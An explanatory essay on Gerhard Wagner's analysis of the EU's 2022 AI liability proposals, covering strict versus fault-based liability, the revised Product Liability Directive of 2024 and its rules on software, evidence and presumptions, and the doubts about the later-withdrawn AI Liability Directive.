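# Gerhard Wagner on the EU's 2022 AI liability proposals and the Brussels Effect

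## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm: the debate up to 2022

Product liability law determines who compensates people when a defective product injures them or damages their property. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two directives to adapt this and related areas of law to software and artificial intelligence. One was a full revision of the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The other, a new AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims under national law. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law and of law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin, assessed both proposals in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022). He welcomed the first, thought it could become a model for the rest of the world (the "Brussels Effect" of his subtitle), and doubted that the second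 was necessary. Both judgments depend on his answer to the older question of who should pay when a machine that makes its own decisions hurts someone.

### Fault, strict liability and the 1985 Directive

Regulators set safety requirements before anything goes wrong, whereas liability rules take effect once harm has happened or a danger has appeared. Wagner (2022), in *Digital Governance*, considers the later timing of liability an advantage because it avoids overregulation. Companies that expect to pay damages still have a reason to prevent accidents, and Wagner judges liability rules mainly by how well they encourage such prevention.

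Fault-based liability arises only if the defendant failed to take proper care. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist must pay because a careful driver would have watched the road. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. Every European legal system has fault-based liability, but they differ greatly on strict liability. French law has something close to a general rule of strict liability for harm done by things, while German law applies it to a list of particular dangers, such as cars, aircraft and installations that affect the environment.

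The 1985 Directive added common European rules. A victim who sues a manufacturer under it must prove that a defect in the product caused damage. A product is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect when the manufacturer put it on the market. The Directive covers death, personal injury, and damage of more than about €500 to privately used property. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

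The Commission describes this as liability without fault because the victim need not prove negligence. Several scholars think the description is misleading. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, calls product liability "a de facto negligence liability". Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, explains that to prove a design defective, a claimant has to show that the manufacturer chose it although a safer one was available, which comes very close to showing a breach of duty. Defective warnings raise the same issue. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was only for manufacturing defects, where a sound production line turns out a bad item. Wagner agrees on the substance, writing that a manufacturer compensates harm caused by a defect, "not by a product pure and simple". This point matters for his case against operator liability.

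The European Parliament asked for a regulation in 2020, but the Commission proposed directives in 2022. An EU regulation applies directly as law in every member state. A directive obliges the states to reach a given result, and each state then enacts it in its own law, a step called transposition.

### What autonomy changes

Wagner stresses that liability rules are mostly neutral about technology and apply to software as they do to horse-drawn coaches and steam engines. Someone who negligently harms another person with an AI system is already liable. In Germany and France, the keeper of a self-driving car is subject to the same strict liability as the keeper of an ordinary one, and German legislators removed any doubt about this in 2021.

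For Wagner, autonomous systems are new in that they shift control from the user to the manufacturer. Unlike a conventional program, which follows a script written in advance, an autonomous system works out its response in the situation it meets, so the user has hardly any influence on how carefully it behaves. The manufacturer has a good deal of influence because it designed the system before release and usually retains some control afterwards through updates and upgrades. Wagner holds that the only legally relevant point is that the system acts without a predetermined script, whether or not engineers would call it "intelligent" or "self-learning". He concludes that lawmakers should tighten the rules for the party that still has control, and he assesses each potentially liable party on that basis.

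### Three candidates: machine, operator, manufacturer

The first candidate for liability was the machine itself. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, possibly an "electronic personality", as one solution to the liability problem. Like a company, a robot with this status could own assets, be party to a lawsuit and owe damages. Wagner finds the idea fascinating but regards it as science fiction for now. An electronic person without money cannot compensate anybody, and its existence would shield the manufacturers and operators behind it. Lawmakers could require minimum capital or compulsory insurance, but the manufacturer or operator would have to provide the capital or pay the premiums, and so would still bear the cost. The victim would also be left with any loss above the robot's capital or insurance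 limit. If there is a good reason to limit what manufacturers owe, Wagner would prefer an explicit cap on damages.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission, rejected legal personality for much the same reasons as he did in its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The experts observed that if a self-driving car were liable in place of its operator and the car's assets ran out, victims would try to reach the person who benefits from the car. If the assets were sufficient, the car's legal personality would be a formality.

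The experts preferred to hold the operator liable, meaning the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from it. They distinguished a frontend operator, who decides on the use of the system, from a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and supplies essential support, such as map data and software updates. The owner of a self-driving car, who chooses when and where to travel, is a frontend operator. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. They kept its scope narrow, having in mind vehicles, drones and delivery robots in public places. They thought it might be unsuitable for a stationary surgical or industrial robot that endangers only a few people, who have other legal protection.

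A 2020 Commission report still left nearly every approach open, according to a 2022 explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted a complete draft regulation on the liability of operators and sent it to the Commission as a recommendation. Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems, including self-driving vehicles, would be strictly liable. For other systems, according to Zech's *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, the operator would be presumed to be at fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

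Parliament adopted the distinction between frontend and backend operators but left the manufacturer's position unclear. A manufacturer that keeps supplying data and services looks like a backend operator, but the draft covered backend operators only if the 1985 Directive did not "already" cover their liability. Zech points out that this wording could exclude manufacturers altogether, because product liability law applies to them in general, or only where that law compensates the loss. On the first reading, Parliament would have imposed strict liability on the owner of a self-driving car and left its manufacturer under the old, defect-based rule.

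In 2022 the Commission focused on manufacturers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covered software, and the rules of evidence in its draft AI Liability Directive also mostly concerned manufacturers. Wagner welcomed the rejection of Parliament's plan for strict operator liability "emphatically and without reservations". He also noted that the Commission had promised to review the idea some years later, and he feared that Parliament would revive it during the negotiations, which he wrote would be "the worst of all possible outcomes".

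### Is strict operator liability that bad?

Wagner's main argument is that people who cannot prevent harm by taking more precautions should not be strictly liable for it. He compares a self-driving car with a bus. Nobody would make bus passengers pay for an accident that the bus causes, and the person in a self-driving car is also a passenger, with no control over speed or steering. The manufacturer has to keep it that way for safety.

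Economists of law would reply that the number of accidents depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. A fault rule influences only how careful they are. Drivers who take due care owe nothing, however far they drive, so the rule gives them no reason to consider whether another trip is worth its risk. Strict liability gives them a reason, because they pay for every accident. This is the standard argument for strict liability, and it applies even to a passenger who cannot steer, because the passenger can still decide whether to travel.

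Wagner concedes that operators control how much they use a system. But he argues that the law can influence this through the manufacturer, who can base the system's price on how intensively it is used, as motor insurers already do with premiums.

Suppose that a self-driving car causes an average of 3 cents of accident harm per kilometre, and that the manufacturer must pay for all of it. An owner who travels 5,000 kilometres a year causes €150 of expected harm, and one who travels 30,000 causes €900. If the manufacturer charges each of them a flat €525 a year, the second owner pays too little, and neither pays more in accident charges for travelling an extra kilometre. Now suppose that an owner is considering a ten-kilometre trip that is worth 20 cents to her after fuel and other costs but causes 30 cents of expected harm. She will take the trip under the flat charge, but she will stay at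 home if the manufacturer charges 3 cents per kilometre, just as she would if she were strictly liable herself.

So the reply works if the manufacturer pays for all the harm. It does not have to under the 1985 Directive, and would not have to under the revision Wagner supports, because both require a defect. Suppose that defects account for only a third of the harm in the example. The manufacturer then needs to recover 1 cent per kilometre, the trip costs the owner 10 cents in accident charges, and she takes it. Other people bear the remaining 20 cents of expected harm. For the price to cover all the harm, lawmakers would have to make manufacturers liable even without a defect. Wagner would consider that for a future dominated by AI systems but thinks the current technology does not justify it.

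For cars, the law already closes the gap by holding the keeper strictly liable. Wagner accepts this form of operator liability and cites it as a reason why new rules are unnecessary, which is hard to square with his example of the bus passengers. The two could be reconciled by treating the keeper's liability as a way to insure victims that has little effect on how people behave. Zech similarly describes the German rule as an instrument for distributing risk. But if that justifies strict liability for the keeper of a car, it may also justify it for the operator of a delivery robot. The Expert Group gives the example of a factory robot that leaves its path after a sensor fault, runs into the street and hits a passer-by. Existing motor liability may not apply there, and the experts want the factory to pay without proof of fault. The operator can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.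 This helps the victim, who can sue the business operating the robot and leave the technical dispute to it and its insurer. Wagner's argument is explicitly about deterrence, so it is much weaker against a rule meant to compensate victims.

Most scholars on the other side do not defend Parliament's draft as it stood. Zech argues that judges know less about the risks of a new technology than developers and commercial operators do, so they are badly placed to set the right standard of care. Under strict liability, the better-informed developers and operators must decide whether an activity is worth its expected harm, and they profit from making it safer. Strict liability also covers risks that nobody could have known about, for which a fault rule gives victims nothing. Like Wagner, Zech therefore looks first to the manufacturer. He would add strict liability only for operators whose main business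 is running digital systems, and would exempt consumers, who have neither the knowledge nor the control.

Hacker goes further and would hold both manufacturers and professional users of certain high-risk systems strictly liable, so victims would not have to show a defect or a breach of duty. Besides the argument from the level of use, he argues that courts would avoid costly and error-prone inquiries into complex technology, and that those who benefit from a system would bear its full costs. In support of the first point, he draws on earlier work by Gerald Spindler, another German scholar of technology law, to argue that a strict rule need not wait for technical standards that define a defect or a duty of care. In *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Spindler also argues for a stricter model than the Commission's, and Wagner names both men among those who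 call for strict operator liability.

A perfectly accurate recruitment program still harms the applicants it rejects, and a rule based on causation alone would make its user pay all of them. Hacker therefore limits strict liability to systems that should cause no harm when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For recruitment or credit scoring, he would presume a defect or fault and let the defendant disprove it. Consumers would remain liable only for fault, and caps on damages would keep the risk insurable. Wagner's objection to strict liability "across the board" does not apply to this proposal.

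### From the passenger to the business with an AI agent

The self-driving car is the most favourable case for Wagner's argument, because its passenger controls almost nothing. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks and operates other programs along the way, can leave much more to the business that uses it. A property company might, for example, have an agent manage the boilers in its buildings. The company would decide whether the agent may only report faults or may also change pressure limits, which controls it can access, and whether an engineer must approve a change. These are decisions about care, separate from how often the agent runs. The agent's manufacturer would not know the boilers and might never learn what the company had permitted.

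For Wagner, a company that uses an AI system remains liable for fault, and the revised directive treats it as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. But a company that only chooses among the available settings has probably not modified anything, and Wagner expects users' duties of care to remain limited to handling the system properly. He expects this because he assumes users have no say in the decisions that matter for safety, but a company that chooses the settings does. The Expert Group's list of duties fits this case better, since it requires operators to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. Decisions about permissions fit naturally under the duties to choose and monitor.

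The experts also propose a rule between fault and full strict liability. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that its staff wrongfully cause, even if it selected and supervised them well. The experts argue that a business that gives the same work to a machine should be liable to the same extent, because otherwise it could avoid liability by replacing people with machines. A hospital would be liable for a surgical robot's unforeseeable malfunction, as it is for a surgeon's error. It is hard to define when a machine has "misbehaved". The experts reached no final conclusion, but leaned towards applying the standard for humans until machines outperform them, and then the standard of comparable technology on the market.

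Wagner's argument is therefore much stronger for the consumer in the car than for the property company. For the company, "the worst of all possible outcomes" is too strong. A fault rule with demanding duties might well be enough, though strict liability becomes attractive where courts cannot yet say what permissions a careful business would give an agent, which is Zech's problem of knowledge. Neither Parliament's draft nor Hacker's scheme would make every such business strictly liable, since both reserve strict liability for high-risk systems. Where an agent loses somebody's money without injuring anyone or damaging anything, strict liability would usually not help the victim anyway, because in most of Europe it typically covers only physical harm to people and property, as the Expert Group notes.

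## The revised Product Liability Directive: Wagner's assessment and the law that followed

The Commission's 2022 proposal on manufacturers' liability kept the 1985 Directive's core requirement that a product be defective, but changed much else. The new rules apply to products of every kind, from bicycles to language models. Wagner called the proposal "an impressive achievement, worthy of full support".

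The original Directive took almost ten years to negotiate, but the EU institutions agreed on the revised text in little more than a year. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 appeared in the Official Journal in November 2024. Wagner assessed the result in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) and again, for German readers, in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* (2025). The table compares the proposal, his opinion of it at the time and the final law on the points where he asked for changes or the text changed.

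| Subject | 2022 proposal | His view in 2022 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All software is a product | Right, but better to begin with standard software | All software, even if written to order (art. 4(1)) |
| Open-source software | Exempt, but only in the recitals (the explanatory preamble) | Put the exemption in the articles | Exempt if developed or supplied non-commercially (art. 2(2)) |
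| Damaged property | Excluded if used only for work | Cover all property | As proposed (art. 6(1)(b)) |
| Lost data | Excluded if used only for work | Cover all data | Excluded if used for work at all (art. 6(1)(c)) |
| People who substantially modify a product | Liable as manufacturers | Harsh on hobbyists | Liable only if they then market it or put it into service (art. 8(2)) |
| Cases too complex to prove | Presumption of defect or causation (draft art. 9(4)) | Delete | Kept in a revised form (art. 10(4)) |

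### Software as a product

The 1985 Directive applied to "movables" and to electricity, which left it unclear whether software was included. The German text used a word for physical things. Lawyers could read the mention of electricity as one example of an intangible product or as the only one the drafters meant to include. Many argued that a CD with a faulty program on it is a defective product because the CD is a physical thing. The Court of Justice of the EU undermined this argument in 2021 in the *Krone* case, which concerned wrong medical advice in a newspaper. It held that the advice was not a product, even though the newspaper was one. By the same logic, Wagner wrote, bugs in a program do not make a DVD defective.

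The 2022 proposal settled the matter by adding software to the definition of a product. This makes little difference to a carmaker, who was already liable for a car with faulty software. It matters more to companies that sell software on its own and to the programmer who supplied the car's software, who is now liable as the maker of a component. A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the connection. Live traffic data for a car's navigation system would qualify. However, the maker of a smartphone is not liable for the content of apps that its owner installs.

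Wagner would have started by covering only standard software, sold like any other product, and left programs written for a single customer to the law on services. He worried that legislators can easily go too far in one step, whereas courts extend the law case by case. The 2024 Directive makes no exception for custom software, and it also covers software that customers use over the internet by subscription.

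Wagner got the open-source exception he wanted. He had pointed out that a volunteer's code often ends up in a package that a company sells, which could make the volunteer liable as a component manufacturer. Article 2(2) now protects the volunteer, while the company remains liable for the whole package. By 2024 Wagner doubted that the exception was necessary, because he thought a consistent definition of marketing, limited to commercial activity, would have achieved the same result.

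The *Krone* rule still applies to pure information, such as the text of an e-book. Wagner thinks it also applies to a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. Yet in 2025 he expected the new rules to have far-reaching consequences for large language models such as ChatGPT. If a chatbot describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, its answer is information, like the newspaper's advice in *Krone*. But the chatbot's software produces the answer, whereas a newspaper only carries text that somebody wrote, and people use chatbots in large part to get reliable answers. That is a good reason to treat a dangerous answer as possible evidence of a defect in the software. Wagner does not settle the point, so the courts will have to decide it.

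### After the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, a court asked whether the product was defective when the manufacturer put it on the market. If the manufacturer can still change the product remotely, the 2024 Directive extends the relevant period until the manufacturer gives up control. A carmaker is therefore liable for a faulty update it sends out three years after the sale. Wagner supported this but wanted courts to apply the later date only to the update, so that they would not judge old hardware by new standards.

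A manufacturer is also liable if the product becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary security update. Recital 51 nevertheless states that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this sentence a mystery, since a company that must pay for the consequences of a missing update has a duty under liability law to supply it. The recital is correct only in that a customer cannot use the Directive to demand the update. The Directive does not specify how long the duty lasts, but claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly, which limits how long the manufacturer is exposed to liability.

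### What victims can claim

The 2024 Directive abolishes the €500 deductible for property damage and the option for member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability. Wagner welcomed both changes. His main complaint concerns the exclusion of property used only for business. He gives the example of a defective bicycle that swerves and makes two cars collide, one private and the other used only for business. Under the Directive, the bicycle's manufacturer must compensate the private owner but not the business. Wagner objects that the use of the damaged car has nothing to do with the cause of the accident. The business can still sue under national law, so Europe keeps two overlapping systems of product liability.

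On data, the legislators moved further from his position. The 2022 proposal would have covered a folder containing both family photographs and invoices, because its owner did not use it exclusively for work. On Wagner's reading, the final text excludes it. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a news item for German consumers, Nicolas (2026) presents claims for lost data as one of the main changes. Wagner considers these claims almost meaningless in practice. Losing family photographs may be very painful, but it rarely costs money, and German law does not compensate this kind of distress. Most of the financial losses from destroyed data fall on businesses, which the Directive does not cover.

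### Whom victims can sue

Someone who buys a faulty charger directly from a seller in Shenzhen may have nobody in the EU to sue under the 1985 Directive. It made importers liable, but a direct sale may not involve one. The 2024 Directive also makes the foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable and, if there is neither a representative nor an importer, the fulfilment service provider. This is a company, other than a postal service, that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch for the seller.

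An online platform that provides such services can be liable on this basis. A platform that only brings buyers and sellers together is liable only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product, and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month. A California appeal court went much further in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), holding Amazon liable for a third party's product. Wagner rejects that solution because a mere marketplace never handles the goods. He concedes that the European scheme is complicated enough to discourage claims.

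The new defendants are useful to victims only if they can pay. Many representatives act for a large number of foreign manufacturers and, Wagner reports, are not always financially sound. He suggests that member states require them to carry insurance, perhaps for €85 million, the amount of the old German cap. Industry may have given up that cap without resistance because most consumer goods now come from outside the EU, which left European manufacturers with less reason to defend it.

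The final directive largely resolves Wagner's worry about hobbyists. The 2022 proposal could have made anyone who substantially modified a product liable as its manufacturer. He reads the final text as making a professional car tuner liable, but not someone who rebuilds a pickup truck at weekends and later sells it.

### What makes a product defective

Wagner argues that a court cannot rely on public opinion to determine how much safety people are entitled to expect. Most people expect products to be safe and have never considered what additional safety would cost. Since no product can be perfectly safe, he concludes that the court has to compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent.

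In an invented example, a carmaker can install a sensor for €20 per car that reduces the number of cars causing a €200,000 accident from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of accidents falls from €60 to €20 per car. Because the sensor saves €40 and costs €20, a car without it is defective. A second sensor would prevent the remaining accident, but it costs €30 and saves only €20. A car without the second sensor is therefore not defective, and the victim of that accident gets nothing under the Directive.

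Courts make much the same comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent, so Wagner denies that product liability is really strict. He finds support in the 2024 Directive, which requires courts to consider how people could foreseeably use the product and does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one appears later. The Directive also keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, though member states may remove it. But liability is strict for manufacturing defects, and for importers and retailers who had nothing to do with the design. In 2024 Wagner therefore settled on the description "a hybrid regime".

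This reading is persuasive for design defects, but it is not settled law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighs costs and benefits, while the French Court of Cassation has refused to do so for medicines. The preamble to the 2024 Directive still refers to liability without fault.

Under the final text, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Wagner reads this narrowly, so that a diesel car that breaks emission limits would not count as defective in a claim over a traffic accident. He also thinks compliance with safety law should not automatically protect a manufacturer from liability, especially when the rules are as general as those in the AI Act.

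### Should AI manufacturers pay even without a defect?

Philipp Hacker and Herbert Zech favor strict liability for some AI systems, which would make manufacturers pay without proof of a defect. In the example, the carmaker would then also pay the remaining €20 per car. It would still install the first sensor and leave out the second, because the second costs €30 and the carmaker would pay only €20 without it. The main difference is that all buyers would share the cost of the last accident through the price of the car, instead of one victim bearing it.

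The result changes if the carmaker knows more than the court. Suppose its engineers have found a way to make the second sensor for €15, but nobody outside the company knows. Leaving the sensor out is now a defect, since the sensor would save €20, but the victim may be unable to prove that the cheaper version was possible. The carmaker can therefore save €15 per car by leaving it out. If it had to pay for every accident, it would install the sensor. This is Zech's problem of knowledge. It is likely to be common with AI systems, because outsiders rarely know which safer versions a developer could have built.

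Wagner defended the defect requirement partly because he regarded mass harm from AI as a distant possibility and thought AI unlikely to cause more harm than systems under human control. That is a weak argument against strict liability, since the manufacturer of a safer system would also pay less in damages. His stronger objection is that a special rule for AI would treat similar products differently, while dropping the requirement for all products is not realistic. But the law already makes some exceptions. Germany adopted a somewhat stricter regime for drug manufacturers after the thalidomide disaster, and the 2024 Directive preserves it. An exception for certain AI systems would need a similarly good reason. The difficulty of proving a defect could be one, though its strength depends on how much the new rules of evidence help claimants.

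### How a victim can prove the case

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a robot lawnmower leaves its owner's garden and cuts a neighbour's foot. The neighbour sues the manufacturer.

The neighbour first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the mower's logs and test reports, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees the documents. Gerald Spindler feared that such orders would bring American-style pre-trial discovery to Europe. Wagner disagreed, because the plausibility requirement and the European rule that the loser pays the costs discourage abusive claims. The final text also lets the manufacturer demand evidence from the neighbour, which Wagner says has no precedent in the earlier EU disclosure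 rules.

The court must presume a defect, meaning that the manufacturer has to disprove it, in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The mower breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as a rule requiring the blade to stop when someone lifts the machine.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury.

Wagner expects the presumption for malfunctions to matter most for digital products, because it applies when a product behaves differently from what its software was meant to make it do.

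Once the neighbour has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. A cut foot is typical of a blade that fails to stop. National courts already reason this way, so the presumption is not controversial.

Draft article 9(4) went further and applied when technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. The victim then had to show that the product "contributed" to the damage and that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. Wagner found this confused, arguing that a victim who has proved that the product contributed has already proved causation, so there is nothing left to presume. He also saw no point in giving the defendant a separate right to contest these conditions, since any defendant can do that anyway.

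The argument does not prove that a *defect* in the mower caused the injury. The mower certainly contributed, because its blade cut the neighbour's foot, but she might have put her foot under it.

Wagner also argued that the provision was unnecessary, because a court has no reason to assume a defect if the product has not malfunctioned or broken any safety rule and the manufacturer has disclosed everything. That may be true of a lawnmower, but it is less convincing for medical software that recommends slightly too high a dose for one patient. Nothing has obviously malfunctioned, and the disclosed material may consist of a model that no expert can fully explain. The preamble to the 2024 Directive expressly mentions claimants who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

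The legislators kept the rule Wagner wanted to delete but removed the wording he had criticised. Under article 10(4), a court must presume a defect, causation or both if the victim still faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure of evidence, and shows that they are likely. The final text omits the word "contributed" and the separate right to contest, and the defendant can rebut this presumption like any other.

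In 2025 Wagner no longer argued for deletion but urged German legislators to specify that "likely" means a probability above 50 per cent. This is sensible, because with a lower threshold manufacturers could have to pay for products that were probably safe. With that 50 per cent threshold, article 10(4) would help victims considerably in Germany, where judges must normally be convinced of a disputed fact, but would change little in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on what is more likely than not.

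### The law in December 2026

Wagner's overall opinion remained favourable, though in 2024 he raised a new doubt about whether the EU had needed to legislate at all, since courts could have reached many of the same results by interpreting the 1985 Directive. Given the political pressure to act, he thought the new law "the best one could hope for". In 2025 he called it a great achievement and preferred it to detailed safety regulation like the AI Act, because courts decide after an accident, when they know much more about the risk and how to prevent it. He also asked the German parliament to fix what he saw as the law's main flaw by protecting property used for work. France had done this under the 1985 Directive, and the Court of Justice had allowed it.

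The 2024 Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for transposing it. The 1985 Directive continues to govern older products. In Germany, Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the Bundestag would vote on the government's bill on 8 October 2026. The Bundestag passed the bill that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

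Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. He nevertheless tells Austrian software businesses that the new liability begins on 9 December. That is premature, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. Where they cannot, a person injured by defective software may have to sue the state for its delay.

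## The AI Liability Directive: why Wagner doubted it and how it was withdrawn

The revised Product Liability Directive gives people a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product, but only for certain kinds of harm. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased recruitment program has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The same applies to anyone suing the business that used the program. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made such claims easier to prove.

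The proposed AI Liability Directive would only have added court orders to disclose evidence and two presumptions, much like those in the Product Liability Directive. The Commission intended these aids for "any type of damage and any type of victim", so companies could have used them as well as individuals. The directive would not have created any new claims. National law would still have determined what counts as fault, which losses deserve compensation and how much the defendant owes.

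### What a victim would still have had to prove

Suppose a company uses a program to rank job applicants, and the program gives a qualified woman a low score. She suspects that the developer trained it on poor data, and she sues. In an ordinary fault-based claim, she has to prove that the developer breached a duty of care, that the breach caused the low score, and that the company rejected her because of that score.

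The proposed presumption of causation in article 4(1) covered only the link between the breach and the score. A court would have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely in the circumstances. The applicant would still have had to prove the breach and that the score affected the company's decision. The duty breached would also have had to be directly intended to prevent the damage she suffered. The developer could have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that she would have received the same score with better data.

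Disclosure could have helped her prove the breach. If the developer refused to show her its records, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing, as long as she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If the developer disobeyed such an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question. The court could then have relied on that presumed breach to presume that it caused the low score. Wagner calls this a "cascade" of presumptions. The applicant would still have had to prove that she was rejected because of the score.

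She might have failed there. Frattone (2025), in *Anatomy of a Fall*, points to a recital that excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or a recommendation. If a recruiter looked at the ranking and made the final choice, the developer could have argued that the directive did not apply. Frattone thinks courts could have avoided this result by following an EU Court of Justice judgment on credit scores and asking whether the program's output had substantially shaped the human decision.

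The rules also depended on who the defendant was and whether the AI Act classified the system as high-risk, as it does many systems used in recruitment, law enforcement and border control.

| Defendant | Disclosure orders | Breaches that could trigger the presumption of causation | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Only listed AI Act duties: data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, corrective action | No presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise |
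| Professional user of a high-risk system | Yes | Ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor or suspend the system, feeding it irrelevant data, or breaching other duties of care | Same as for providers |
| Provider or professional user of any other system | No | Any duty directly intended to prevent the damage | The court must find causation excessively difficult to prove |

Wagner found the closed list of duties for providers of high-risk systems hard to justify. A provider that breached a duty not on the list would have escaped the presumption, even though its system was more dangerous than most. He conceded that the listed duties of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were probably broad enough to cover what tort law normally requires.

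### Why Wagner thought it largely redundant

The provider in the AI Act is essentially the manufacturer in the Product Liability Directive. Someone injured by an AI system can already use that directive's disclosure orders and presumptions against the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive presumes a defect where the AI Liability Directive would have presumed a breach of duty. Wagner regards this as a matter of terminology because he sees little difference between a design defect and negligence. He concluded that the AI Liability Directive would "play no role at all" in claims against manufacturers for personal injury and damage to private property.

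The Product Liability Directive does not apply to users unless they substantially modify the product. Wagner thought the AI Liability Directive would not do much to fill this gap, because the draft AI Act required little of users beyond following the instructions, monitoring the system and giving it suitable data. A user who did all this would not have breached any duty, and the presumption of causation helped claimants only if there was a breach.

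This is the weaker half of the argument, because a business that sets an AI agent's permissions makes safety decisions of its own. If the property company with the boilers carelessly lets its agent raise the pressure, and a boiler injures a tenant, the agent may not be defective. In that case, the tenant has a fault-based claim against the company but no claim under the Product Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal left room for duties of care under national law, so it could have helped the tenant. The presumption would have added little if the permission obviously led to the accident, but an order to disclose the agent's logs could have been valuable if the system was high-risk.

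### Harms outside the Product Liability Directive

Wagner accepted that the AI Liability Directive would make a difference where the Product Liability Directive does not cover the harm. In his example, an autonomous vehicle causes an accident that damages a private car and a delivery van. Only the private car's owner can claim under the Product Liability Directive. The van's owner must rely on national tort law, which imposes similar duties on the manufacturer but lacks the same disclosure orders and presumptions. The AI Liability Directive would have supplied them if the driving software was at fault, but not if the brakes had failed for a mechanical reason.

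The proposal would also have applied to violations of personality rights, which protect a person's dignity, reputation and privacy, and sometimes protect against discrimination. Wagner saw an important role for the AI Act in these cases. In Germany, a person can claim damages from someone who breaks a protective norm, meaning a law intended to protect that person's interests. German and English courts already treat some product safety rules this way, and Wagner thinks they must do the same with duties in the AI Act. In countries without a separate claim of this kind, a court can still use those duties to decide what a careful developer would have done.

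This could decide whether the rejected applicant has a claim at all. German law on personality rights requires discrimination to insult or devalue the victim in a way that she or others can perceive. A low score that nobody outside the company sees would probably not qualify. But one of the AI Act's main purposes is to protect fundamental rights, including equal treatment, so Wagner thought it might lead courts to take a more generous approach. The applicant would then rely on the AI Act for the duty, German law for the claim and the AI Liability Directive for help with proof. He considered this combination very complex for the "very limited benefits" it offered victims.

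Pure economic loss is financial harm that does not result from injury or property damage. Product safety law has not traditionally protected people against it. But the draft AI Act repeatedly mentioned banks, and Wagner concluded that it protected people against some financial harm caused by banks' AI systems. This might allow a claim over a refused loan or bad advice from an automated investment adviser.

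He warned courts not to go much further. He quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who in 1931 feared that careless accountants would face liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", since any number of people may rely on a faulty audit. The warning fits an AI-generated market forecast that thousands of investors read better than it fits a credit-scoring program, because the bank knows who applied and each wrong score affects a particular person. Wagner's other objection, that tort law should not create duties that belong in contracts, is stronger for credit scoring.

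Philipp Hacker drew the opposite conclusion from these gaps. The subtitle of his 2022 study of the two proposals calls them a "half-hearted approach", and he argued for extending product liability itself to discrimination and financial loss. Wagner replied that strict liability for financial loss is unacceptable, and that personality rights require courts to balance competing interests, which they cannot do when they only ask whether a product is defective. Yet this reply strengthens the case for the AI Liability Directive, which would have left the balancing to national courts and only helped claimants obtain and use evidence.

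How much the proposal mattered therefore depends on how common such harms are. The European court disputes over automated decisions that Frattone cites concern credit scoring in Germany and Austria and welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands. None involved physical injury. There are only a few of these cases, and she chose them to illustrate problems of transparency, but they suggest that Wagner may have treated some of the most common harms from AI as marginal. He doubted that software discriminates more than human decision-makers do, but even if he is right, a rejected applicant still has to find out how the program reached its result.

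Frattone supported the proposal's aims but found serious flaws in it. Terms such as "plausibility" and "excessively difficult" were vague enough for national courts to apply them differently, and companies would still have needed advice on each country's law of fault. She therefore expected the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses.

### From the 2024 study to the withdrawal

Wagner ended his assessment by wondering whether such modest benefits would be enough to get such a complex proposal through the legislative process. The proposal never became law. The EU institutions suspended their discussions until they had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent an updated text that matched the Act's wording.

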